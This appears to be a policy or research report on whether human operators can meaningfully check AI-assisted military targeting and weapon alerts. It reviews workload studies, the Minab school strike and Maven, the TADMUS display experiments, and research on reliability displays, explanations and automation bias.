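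For an armed or target-finding drone, most of the interaction may be checking alerts. If each drone raises an alert every ten minutes and a check takes 90 seconds, the first formula gives seven drones (600/90 + 1, rounded down). If each raises one every two minutes, it gives two. The number of drones a crew can handle therefore depends as much on the false alarm rate as on how well the drones fly.

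Experiments have found very different limits for different jobs. In an earlier study by Cummings and Guerlain, operators supervised simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles that could change targets in flight. Performance and situation awareness were markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both a slow and a fast pace. Cummings and colleagues note that air traffic studies found a similar drop beyond 16 aircraft.

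A field trial got much further. Julie Adams and colleagues, in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), studied exercises run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at Army urban training sites. One commander sent out about 100 ground and air robots and completed the missions, although the commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. The commander was far from a junior operator, having belonged to the team that put the swarm system together. The commander also gave orders to groups of robots and did not have to confirm a target's identity for each robot. The trial is therefore good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots, but not that one person can check the targets those robots select.

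### Whether AI targeting outruns human checking

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing was probably the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which heard from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. According to Lenta.ru's Russian summary of the coverage, *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), the question is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a real choice.

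Targeting has become faster. The Pentagon's main tool for it is the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program and can suggest targets. Stanley (2026), testifying for the Pentagon in May, said Maven had cut the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that over 1,000 targets were selected in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as before Maven.

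A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers work in parallel, so each target can get more time than that. Fifty reviewers on 12-hour shifts would have 36 minutes per target, and five would have less than four. The public figures give the number of targets but not the number of reviewers, so they don't show whether the checking was adequate. A shorter total time doesn't prove that anyone cut the checking either. Software could reduce ten hours of collecting and formatting to five minutes while somebody still spends an hour looking at the result.

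The military can check a fixed site months before a war, but it may have only minutes to check a moving launcher. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military AI is at present mostly for unknown and moving targets. The witnesses' claim is most believable for these targets. It also has some support from Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, who told Albergotti that he saw a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Analysts quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* share his worry, though both are informed warnings rather than measurements.

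One proposed remedy is a bipartisan bill, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, with an exemption for missile defence. The exemption makes sense given how little time Patriot operators have to decide. A critical article in Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that rigidly requiring real-time approval could lead to American and civilian deaths, but acknowledges that the bill's wording allows people to exercise judgement earlier. That reading is fair, and for fixed targets earlier judgement is better anyway.

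### The checks before the Minab strike

Much of this debate stems from the attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. A UN fact-finding mission found that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts of the dead range from 165 to over 170. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

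The American findings are known only through the press. In March, the New York Times reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Just Security traces the outdated data to the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding of the site. It adds that investigators were examining whether an AI system had contributed, which officials called unlikely. By July the results were still unpublished, and CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had published nothing by 23 October.

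The more detailed accounts of the checks all come from unnamed sources or from descriptions of normal practice. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they think missed new walls and a separate entrance in the satellite images. They think the compound next to the school had probably been on a target list for years. Reviewers would normally recheck such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could ask for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one here. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying the site was a school, and describes a target database from the 1980s that people still update largely by hand.

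Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by EconoTimes, described a larger role for Maven. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. They also said that civilian harm specialists never assessed the site. This is a serious allegation of automation bias, but it will remain unconfirmed until the Pentagon publishes its inquiry or somebody else obtains the records.

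The two accounts could both be partly true. People could have left the record out of date, Maven could have passed it on, and other people could have accepted it because it came from Maven. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly objects to the internal report's verdict of human error, because the software shapes what people see. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", KTVZ reports, and the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final call at Minab. Both could be right even if that person checked nothing.

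Minab is therefore a weak example of AI working too fast for humans to check. There was time for a check, at least in the years before the war, and a short one might have been enough, since even Iranian business listings included the school. The problem seems to have been wrong information, and perhaps also that nobody was assigned to check it. The pace of the first day may have made the last review hastier, but no published evidence shows whether that review happened or how long it took. The proposed check against a non-AI source might not have saved the school, because the old database was a non-AI source and would have confirmed the mistake.

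Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares recent images with old ones could well catch a new wall that a tired analyst would miss. It will also raise false alarms, and if it flags 5% of 1,000 valid targets, someone has to find time for 50 more reviews.

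## Choosing what the display shows

If ordinary crews have time for the job, the programme can then design their screen. A good screen shortens each check and leaves the operator with less to remember. It can't supply facts that nobody has put into the system, and a misleading screen can make a crew perform worse than with no aid.

### The display the Navy built after the Vincennes

The most thorough attempt to design a better screen for this work came from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that the US Navy started after the Vincennes shootdown and ran for about nine years. Its display was for the captain and the tactical action officer, who decide whether to fire, not for the sailors at the consoles.

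The researchers first watched experienced officers fight simulated air battles on existing equipment. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and misremembered whether a track was climbing or descending. So experts in a laboratory made the same altitude mistake as the Vincennes crew. Officers also tended to keep their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later.

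An earlier analysis found that 87% of officers' exchanges about the situation involved matching it to something they had seen before. Another 12% involved building a story to explain puzzling facts. The designers therefore made some parts of the display for quick recognition and others for slower reasoning. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe six parts in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*.

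| Part of the display | What it showed | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Labelled speed, altitude, course and range, and whether the system considered the track a threat | Numbers that were hard to find and read |
| Track history | A graph of the track's movements, with the reach of both sides' weapons | Forgetting what the track had been doing |
| Response manager | Planned actions, with the earliest and latest point at which each would work | Forgotten warnings and defensive measures |
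| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the threat assessment, and the assumptions behind it | Clinging to a first impression |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares showing how well the track fitted known types | Slow matching by memory |
| Priority list and alerts | Tracks in order of urgency, with the latest alert for each | Attending to one track and missing others |

Eight expert teams each fought four simulated battles, two with the new display beside their usual equipment and two without it. With the display, they picked out significantly more of the important tracks early and midway through the battles and were more likely to take the required defensive actions on time. They also spent less time asking each other for basic facts such as speed and IFF replies.

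Late in the battles, teams found the important tracks about as well without the display. The display made no difference to how often they warned aircraft or illuminated them with radar. That result is hard to interpret, because a captain who is confident an aircraft is harmless has good reason to leave it alone. The officers made little use of the coloured squares, and the designers dropped them from the next version.

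The test didn't show that the display prevents mistaken shootdowns, because the published results include no count of shots at friendly or civilian aircraft. Acting sooner against real threats is valuable, but a crew that is quicker to defend itself might also be quicker to fire at an airliner. The officers thought the list of evidence for and against would help prevent such mistakes, which is encouraging but is only their opinion. The researchers also lacked the resources to test the parts separately, so it isn't known how much of the benefit came from any one of them, such as the altitude graph.

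Morrison and colleagues suspected that less experienced people would gain more. Schmorrow (1998), in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*, gives some reason for doubt. He tested 12 naval officers on the newer version without training them on it. All had stood watch in a combat information center, and even the less experienced group averaged 44 months at sea. The goal was for 90% of the officers to complete each task, but fewer did on 10 of the 23. Only six correctly identified which tracks were potential threats. One officer complained that the display marked threats in yellow when he expected the Navy's usual red. Three could not tell whether a particular track was close enough to fire its weapons.

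The display met Schmorrow's goal for officer satisfaction but missed those for task completion and ease of use, so asking officers only whether they were satisfied would have been misleading. The officers were using the display for the first time, and a short course would probably have prevented many of their errors.

In September 1998 the display was still a prototype, and a formal test aboard a ship was planned for the following year. It is unclear whether the Navy ever installed it as a working system. In a last experiment, described in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith compared eight teams that had the display and extra training with eight that had neither. That comparison could show whether the combination worked, but separating the display's effect from the training's would have meant relying on five teams that tried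 the display alone in 1998.

*Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations* (Osga, 2003) tested the Multimodal Watchstation, a later concept from the Navy's San Diego laboratory. It compared eight nine-person crews on ordinary Aegis equipment with eight five-person crews on the new consoles. In one episode, a track showed signs of hostile intent for several minutes before it attacked. One of the eight Aegis crews noticed its movements, and two queried or warned it. All eight of the smaller crews noticed its movements and queried or warned it.

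Chance alone would rarely produce so wide a gap. But this was one of 25 critical events, and Osga may have picked a favourable one to report in detail. The researchers also tested the two groups about a year apart, and both groups were experts. The watchstation was a concept for trying out ideas and never a product for ships. It drafted orders and reports for the crew to approve, which saves time but raises the question of what people do when a draft is wrong.

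### Describing the situation or recommending an action

A status display describes the situation, such as a track that is descending at 450 knots and has not answered an IFF query. A recommendation display proposes an action, such as firing. Hutchins and colleagues preferred status displays for TADMUS because an officer who is told only to fire has to work backwards to find the reasons. They did not follow this strictly, since the track summary called each track a threat or a non-threat and the response manager listed actions to take.

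Crocoll and Coury compared the two approaches in *Status or Recommendation* (1990), using a simulated task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some participants saw only the aid's identification, some saw only its recommendation on whether to engage, and some saw both. All three groups did better than people without an aid. But when the aid was wrong, performance suffered more among people who saw only the recommendation than among people who saw only the identification.

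Sarter and Schroeder found much the same with trained pilots in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Their 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display describing the icing, and nine had a display with instructions for responding to it. Accurate information of either kind helped. Inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than those with no aid, and the effect was greatest with instructions and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

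*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007) is the closest of these experiments to supervising a weapon. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 participants assign friendly units to attack enemy targets with the help of an automated aid. When the aid was usually right, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended a choice than if it only organised the information. When it was wrong more often, its errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid.

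These results don't settle the choice by themselves, because a recommendation may help more on the many occasions when it is right. Suppose that operators with a recommendation choose correctly 95% of the time when the machine is right and 40% when it is wrong. With a status display, they choose correctly 90% and 65% of the time. If *a* is the share of cases in which the machine is right, the two displays do equally well when:

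0.95*a* + 0.40(1 − *a*) = 0.90*a* + 0.65(1 − *a*)

This gives *a* = 0.25/0.30, or about 83%. Above that accuracy, the recommendation produces fewer mistakes overall. But if a mistake made when the machine is wrong does 20 times as much harm as one made when it is right, perhaps because it kills a friendly crew, the break-even point rises to about 99%. These figures are invented, but a programme could measure all four success rates in a simulator.

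The finding about unfamiliar icing is probably the most relevant to junior operators, since almost any real emergency will be unfamiliar to them. But a status display requires more knowledge from the operator, because a private who sees an object descending at 450 knots with no IFF reply has to know what that combination could mean. None of these three studies compared new missile operators with experienced ones, so it is uncertain whether the advantage of status displays holds for the people with the least training.

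A reasonable compromise is for the display to describe the situation and show separately what the crew's standing orders require in that situation. The TADMUS response manager worked roughly this way. It showed an action such as jamming as a bar on a distance scale, and a moving pointer showed whether the track had come close enough for the action to work. The officer could therefore see both the proposed action and why it was timely.

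### Saying how reliable the system is

Foot soldiers can carry a device similar to an aircraft's IFF. The soldier points it at a target, and a friendly transponder answers. If nothing answers, the device shows "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. How readily the soldier should fire depends on how often unknowns turn out to be enemies.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 participants fight a simulated battle with an identification aid whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of them how reliable the aid was, and those participants adjusted their willingness to fire more appropriately. In a follow-up, *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson put the aid's reliability on the display itself. People relied on the aid more appropriately when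 one symbol showed both the target's identity and the aid's reliability than when the display showed them separately.

An overall reliability figure doesn't show how reliability changes with conditions. Say a system labels tracks correctly 96% of the time when IFF works and 36% when it doesn't, and IFF works 90% of the time. The overall figure is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36%, or 90%. An operator who knows only that figure will trust the system slightly too little when IFF works and far too much when IFF fails.

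In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter had thirty instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with a decision aid for icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half saw its confidence level updated as conditions changed. The pilots who saw updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more willing to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is good evidence for showing reliability case by case, although instructor pilots are far from novices.

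Because hostile tracks are rare, even an accurate system can raise mostly false alerts, so the displayed figure should be the share of similar past alerts that were real. The right response also depends on what is at stake. By the earlier reasoning about Patriot, a one-in-three chance that a track is an anti-radiation missile is a reason to wait, while the same chance that it is a ballistic missile heading for a city is a reason to fire. A junior operator shouldn't have to work that out during an attack, so the crew's orders need to set out the response in advance.

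A reliability figure covers only faults that somebody has anticipated and measured. If radar interference produces a false track that looks perfect, as Hawley believes happened with the F/A-18 in 2003, the system may report high confidence in it. This is a reason to show some of the underlying evidence as well as the figure.

### Sensor faults, modes and the next command

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant became a standard example of a control panel failing to show a fault. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. As Cummings and colleagues recount, nothing on the panel showed the operators that the valve had stuck, and no instrument measured the water in the core. The valve's light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Overwhelmed by hundreds of alarms, the operators fixed on wrong explanations and ignored facts that didn't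 fit.

A missing IFF reply can mislead in the same way when the equipment is failing, as it was on the Gettysburg. "No reply" can mean either that the aircraft didn't respond or that the ship's equipment didn't pick up the response. A display could also show when the equipment last received a good reply from any aircraft and how many times it has needed a reset on this watch.

Such information should probably appear beside the track it affects instead of in a general list of faults. A crew that sees 11 IFF faults a day will get used to the warning light, but the same fault matters much more to an operator deciding whether to fire on a silent track. The direct evidence for this is thin, since it comes mainly from accidents, but there is some experimental support for making gaps visible. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which Army intelligence analysts clung less to their first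 beliefs when a display showed clearly how uncertain enemy positions were.

An operator also needs to know what the machine will do next. In a 1994 study of 20 airline pilots, Sarter and Woods found that they could work their cockpit automation in standard situations but had gaps in their understanding that could matter in unusual and urgent ones. Patriot's tactical director in 2003 seems to have had the same kind of gap when his order to ready the launchers led to two missiles being fired.

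In Schmorrow's study, officers were asked to click on three items in the TADMUS response manager, one of which was to change the ship's automatic close-range gun to "auto/ready". Eleven of the 12 completed the task, but when Schmorrow asked what their clicks had meant, the officers disagreed. About half thought they had given an order or carried out the action. Several thought they had only recorded that it had been done. One thought the actions would take place when the target came within range, and one had no idea. They disagreed as much about what it meant when the item turned grey. One officer took it as a recommendation, and another thought the gun was standing by to fire.

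This part of the display would have passed a test that counted correct clicks. The obvious remedy is to label each control with its effect. "Record gun as ready" and "Switch gun to automatic fire" are longer than "auto/ready", but operators are unlikely to confuse them. If a command will make the system fire at a track it is already following, the label should include that too.

### One option or several

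A system can recommend only its best option or a short list. Mary Cummings examined this choice in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), using simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles that operators could redirect in flight to newly discovered targets. When the computer was wrong, operators who only had to approve its single recommendation chose less accurately than those who picked from several options. Operators approving a single recommendation don't have to compare it with anything, so they have little reason to look for a flaw.

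Showing a list of options isn't automatically safer than showing only the machine's first choice. If the first choice is right 80% of the time and the right answer is in the top three 96% of the time, a list of three lets the operator correct up to 16 errors in every 100 cases. An operator who finds the right answer in half of those gains eight, but loses eight if they also reject the first choice in one in ten of the 80 cases where it was right. Reading a list also takes time that a missile crew may not have.

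The Tomahawk operators were choosing which missile to send, whereas an air defence crew mostly has to decide what a track is. Giving the crew several ways to engage a track doesn't help if the track is a friendly aircraft. The useful alternatives to show are explanations of the track, such as an enemy missile, a friendly aircraft coming in to land, or a false track. The TADMUS basis for assessment did something similar by setting out the evidence for and against different assessments. Hutchins and colleagues included it because people tend to think of only a few explanations early on and find it hard to add others, even when new facts contradict the ones they have.

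Designers must also decide how much detail to show for each option. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One listed the details of every missile and mission, and the other showed the match graphically while a search program narrowed the choices. In preliminary trials, military users found the detailed version too much work but felt that the graphical one left out facts they needed to understand the problem. A summary with details on request might address both complaints if people have time to open the details.

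### What overseers of AI ask for

Researchers have recently started to study what overseers need from the job as well as from the data. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of three specialists in psychology or computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what had helped or frustrated them and designed a better interface on paper.

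Many overseers tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistakes the AI was prone to, or concentrating on borderline cases. They wanted to know clearly what they were responsible for, and they wanted some insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers.

Faas and colleagues derived 12 design considerations from this and from research on job design. They did not test whether an interface that follows these considerations helps people catch more errors. The participants also knew how to grade a test themselves, whereas a new missile operator may never have identified aircraft without the computer. Sorting work by the AI's own uncertainty is also risky, because the AI may be confident when it makes its worst mistakes.

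Contact with other overseers would still be useful for a military crew. On the Gettysburg, for instance, nobody had told the incoming watch about the IFF resets. A short note that stays on the screen from one watch to the next would be an easy way to pass on this kind of information, and writing it would give a junior operator something useful to do in the quiet hours.

### One alert screen, redesigned

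Suppose a Patriot-style console raises an alert about a track like the Tornado's in 2003. The old screen shows a missile symbol heading for the battery and no IFF reply. The redesign below uses invented values and assumes the system is in automatic mode.

| Part of the screen | What the operator sees | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Flight path fits anti-radiation missile" | Wrong descriptions did less harm than wrong recommendations in the experiments by Crocoll and Coury and by Sarter and Schroeder |
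| Reliability, next to the label | "Right 1 time in 3 while IFF is limited" | Current figures helped McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, and Neyedli and colleagues found it better to combine identity with reliability |
| IFF | "No reply. Mode 1 codes not loaded" | The Tornado and Gettysburg cases, and the study of Army intelligence analysts |
| Mode and next event | "Automatic. Fires in 20 seconds unless you press Hold" | Schmorrow's officers disagreed about what their clicks did |
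| Track history | A graph of speed and altitude, with the friendly return route drawn in | Morrison and colleagues tested a similar graph as part of the whole TADMUS display |
| Other explanations | "Friendly aircraft landing: speed, height and route fit. False track: seen by one radar only" | Cummings's retargeting study and the TADMUS basis for assessment |
| Watch note | "IFF reset 3 times since 0100" | The participants in the workshops by Faas and colleagues wanted contact with other overseers |

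The main danger of this design is having too much to read. The first four rows contain 30 words, which take about eight seconds to read at a normal speed of four words a second. Reading all the text takes about 13 seconds. Patriot's automatic mode allows roughly 15 seconds for a veto, so the operator would have almost no time left to think or press anything.

The first four rows should therefore sit together at the top, always in the same places, so that a practised operator only has to read the words that change. The graph belongs beside them because people can take in a shape faster than a column of numbers. The other explanations and the watch note can go below, for when there is more time. TADMUS used a similar layout, with the parts for quick decisions in the upper half, and the officers in the 1996 test looked at that half most. They also found the parts that were mostly text harder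 to use.

The display should use the service's existing colours, given the officer who looked for red and found yellow. The Hold button should stop the engagement of this track alone and let the system keep dealing with others. Patriot crews in 2003 could not easily do this. The display should also make clear how long the hold lasts, because an operator who thinks it is permanent may turn to another track and later find that the system has fired.

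No study has tested these elements together, and some could interfere with each other. An operator who sees a reliability of one in three might dismiss the label before looking at the graph. The "1 time in 3" figure is also the hardest part to supply, because it would have to come from many trials with IFF deliberately impaired. If nobody has run those trials, the screen should show "reliability unknown while IFF is limited" rather than the overall average.

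The return route is accurate only if the battery has received the latest flight plan. The battery that shot down the Tornado had poor communications, so the line on the graph might have been missing or hours old that night. The screen should show the time of the last update next to the route, because an operator who trusts an old route could mistake a friendly aircraft on a new one for a threat.

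## Choosing whether and how the system explains itself

A console that labels a track a missile can also show the operator why. People generally like explanations, and a good one can expose a mistake in seconds. But every explanation takes time to read, and many make people more willing to accept wrong advice. A programme should therefore include an explanation only if it helps its operators catch more errors or wrongly override the system less often.

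### What each kind demands of the operator

Suppose the system labels a track an anti-radiation missile. It could explain the label in at least five ways.

| Kind of explanation | What the operator might see | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | "Most important: angle of descent, then speed" | How well these separate a missile from a landing aircraft |
| Similar past cases | Three recorded tracks that resemble this one, and what each turned out to be | Which resemblances matter |
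| Written reasons | "Descending towards the battery with no IFF reply" | Whether the sentence is true, and whether it is enough |
| Stated plans and uncertainty | "Will fire in 20 seconds. Label right 1 time in 3" | What the crew's orders require at those odds |
| Evidence to check | The track drawn over today's return route for friendly aircraft | How to read the map, and how old the route is |

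Highlighted features look simple, but interpreting them takes background knowledge. An operator who learns that the angle of descent counted most has to know how steeply friendly aircraft come in to land, and new graduates are the least likely to know. Past cases can mislead operators who can't tell a relevant resemblance from an accidental one. For example, three earlier tracks may look alike only because they came from the same training exercise. Written reasons are the easiest to read, so operators may not notice how little they prove, even though the sentence in the table was true of the friendly Tornado shot down in 2003.

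*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) borrows a useful standard from older research on how groups solve puzzles. One member can persuade the others of the right answer only if, among other things, they know enough to recognise it, though they needn't be able to find it themselves. This is fairly encouraging for junior operators, because a course can probably teach people to recognise a friendly return route much faster than it can teach them to identify aircraft from radar tracks in general.

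### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from experiments in which an AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The tasks were civilian, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend or spotting fake reviews. For each result, they recorded whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The table groups the results by kind of explanation.

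| Explanation | Results | Together beat both | Unclear | Together did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features, in text, data or images | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Written reasons | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Similar past cases | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A path drawn through a maze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the unclear cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone, but this was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

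Highlighted features have the worst record, and one of Fok and Weld's examples shows why. An AI labels a hostile film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The highlights look convincing because the praise is in the review, and only someone who reads to the end learns that the reviewer thought the film was terrible. Highlights on the Tornado's descent and heading would have been accurate but misleading in the same way.

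An AI can also be right while highlighting something irrelevant. A person who notices this may wrongly override a correct answer.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. AIhub describes an experiment on matching research papers to reviewers. Highlights made people more confident, and most who saw them found them helpful, but neither result shows that people chose better.

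If the machine is much more accurate than its operator, an explanation that persuades the operator to accept its decisions will reduce wrongful overrides. Several studies in Fok and Weld's survey found that explanations improved people's results in this way, but never above the AI's own accuracy. However, an operator who agrees because the explanation sounds good isn't checking the decision. A programme that wants fewer wrongful overrides would do better to let the machine act by itself in those cases and stop counting the operator as a safeguard.

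### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In their best example, an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding the path could take a long time, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld classified all five clear successes in their collection as allowing this sort of checking, and none of the other 24. Such a clean split could partly reflect hindsight, because they classified the explanations after the results had been published.

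Better evidence comes from experiments that varied how much effort checking took. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five of them, with 731 people in total. When a maze was hard, following the path drawn as an explanation was much easier than solving the maze, and people who saw the explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. Making the explanation harder to follow weakened the benefit. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people had been skipping checks they could have made.

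A popular form of the argument is that an explanation helps only if checking it is faster than redoing the task. Some algebra shows that this is too lenient in one respect. Let *T* be the time to do the task from scratch, *V* the time to check the explanation, and *a* the share of cases in which the machine is right. An operator who checks every answer, and redoes the task whenever the check fails, spends on average:

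*V* + (1 − *a*)*T*

This is less than *T* only if *V* < *aT*. If a full identification takes 35 seconds and the machine is right 80% of the time, the check has to take less than 28 seconds to save any time. If failing IFF equipment reduces the machine's accuracy to one in three, the limit falls to about 12 seconds.

In another respect, the argument is too strict. An operator with 15 seconds to veto can't finish a 35-second task, and a new graduate may be unable to do it at any speed. An explanation that takes 12 seconds to check is then useful because it makes some check possible. For a weapon console, the better criterion is whether the operators in the target audience description can check the explanation before the deadline with the knowledge they have.

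Checking an AI's answer also doesn't supply the right one when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether their AI is right, but the AI is right only 10% of the time. Using it raises Avery's accuracy from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Missile crews are a little better off than Blake, because once they know the system has mislabeled a track, they can often hold fire without working out what the track really is.

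Many explanations help a person check one answer but not the opposite one. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a valid encrypted reply from the right aircraft is strong evidence that it is friendly, but a missing reply can have several causes. The operator can therefore check the machine's reason for a "friendly" label much more easily than its reason for a "hostile" one, even though mistaken "hostile" labels are the ones that cause fratricide. To check a "hostile" label, the operator needs evidence that could show the track to be friendly, such as a flight plan.

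Even if an explanation doesn't let the operator verify anything, it could help by showing which evidence the system has already counted. The Tornado's missing IFF reply had already helped to produce the missile symbol that the operators saw. Suppose that a track is initially 100 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. Its flight path is 10 times as likely if it is a missile, and a missing reply is 5 times as likely. The odds of a missile are then 50 to 100, a chance of 33%. An operator who doesn't know that the symbol already takes the missing reply into account may count it again, which would raise the odds to 250 to 100, or 71%.

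These numbers are invented, but the difference would be enough to turn a reason to wait into a reason to fire. A line such as "Label already counts the missing IFF reply" could keep the operator from counting it twice. For this to work, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning it accurately describes how the system reached its answer. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. They are probably right about mazes, where a path is good or bad however the AI found it, but less so when an operator has to combine the system's conclusion with other evidence.

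### The US Army's work on agent transparency

The Army Research Laboratory has studied explanation mainly as "agent transparency", where an agent is a robot or program that acts with some independence. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed three levels of information that an agent should provide, modelled on the three parts of situation awareness:

- what the agent is doing and plans to do
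- why, including the limits it is working within
- what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews experiments built on these levels. Three of them had broadly favourable results.

| Experiment | Task | Effect on understanding or accuracy | Effect on time and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Watch for threats while keeping track of a robot that carries a squad's supplies | People understood and predicted the robot best when they saw all three levels; showing uncertainty as well added nothing | Workload did not change |
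| Mercado and colleagues | Accept or reject plans for a group of unmanned vehicles | Accuracy was highest with all three levels, including uncertainty | Neither rose |
| Stowers and colleagues | Nearly the same task with an altered display | Accuracy was again highest with everything, including uncertainty | Workload did not change, but responses were slower |

The supply robot experiment measured something Fok and Weld's argument doesn't cover. A soldier walking beside a robot needs to know where it will go next, whether or not its choice is the best. Stated plans can help with this even if they do little to expose errors.

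In another pair of experiments, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a program called RoboLeader suggested changes of route. One group saw only the suggestion, another also saw a short reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. When participants knew little about the alternative route, the short reason reduced complacent agreement and improved their choices without raising their workload. The group that also saw the report's age did about as badly as the group that saw no reason.

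According to the review, the two extra words did so much damage because the time was ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog is still there or that it has cleared, and participants had no rule for deciding. The same problem could affect any display that shows the age of its data, including a friendly return route with the time of its last update. The crew needs to know what to do when the route is an hour old.

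The two groups that did worse also reported more trust in RoboLeader. In a second experiment, participants received information about both routes. Reasons did not help them overall and seemed to harm those who described themselves as prone to complacency. The operators who most need help questioning a machine may therefore benefit least from its reasons.

Two Australian experiments measured acceptance of wrong advice more directly. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had 193 novices choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 missions, with a program recommending one. Some participants saw only the program's final score for each vehicle, while others also saw how it had calculated the scores, with symbols for hazards such as storms.

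Seeing the program's calculation helped people use good advice. They accepted a correct recommendation and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate in 94% of cases, up from 88% without the calculation. Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18, and workload fell slightly. But seeing the calculation didn't help people reject bad advice. When the program was 90% reliable, people rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations if they saw the calculation and 67% if they didn't. When it was only 65% reliable, people who saw the calculation rejected 76%. They seem to have looked less carefully at a program that was usually right, which may be why the calculation didn't help them catch its mistakes.

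In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) used a similar task to separate the effect of the supporting information from that of the recommendation. Their 142 students chose the right vehicle 85% of the time without a recommendation and 89% with one. With both a recommendation and the supporting information, they reached 91%, which was better than people choosing without advice and better than the program itself, which was right 82.5% of the time. Most of the studies in Fok and Weld's collection failed to show this result. It also fits Fok and Weld's argument, because participants could check the program's sums against the original figures on the map.

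People who got the information without a recommendation chose no better than people who got neither. They were slightly better at noticing inaccurate information than people who also got a recommendation, at 94% against 93%. This is some evidence that a recommendation discourages scrutiny, but the difference is tiny. The apparent advantage of combining information with a recommendation is also uncertain, because the test of whether one changed the effect of the other was not statistically significant.

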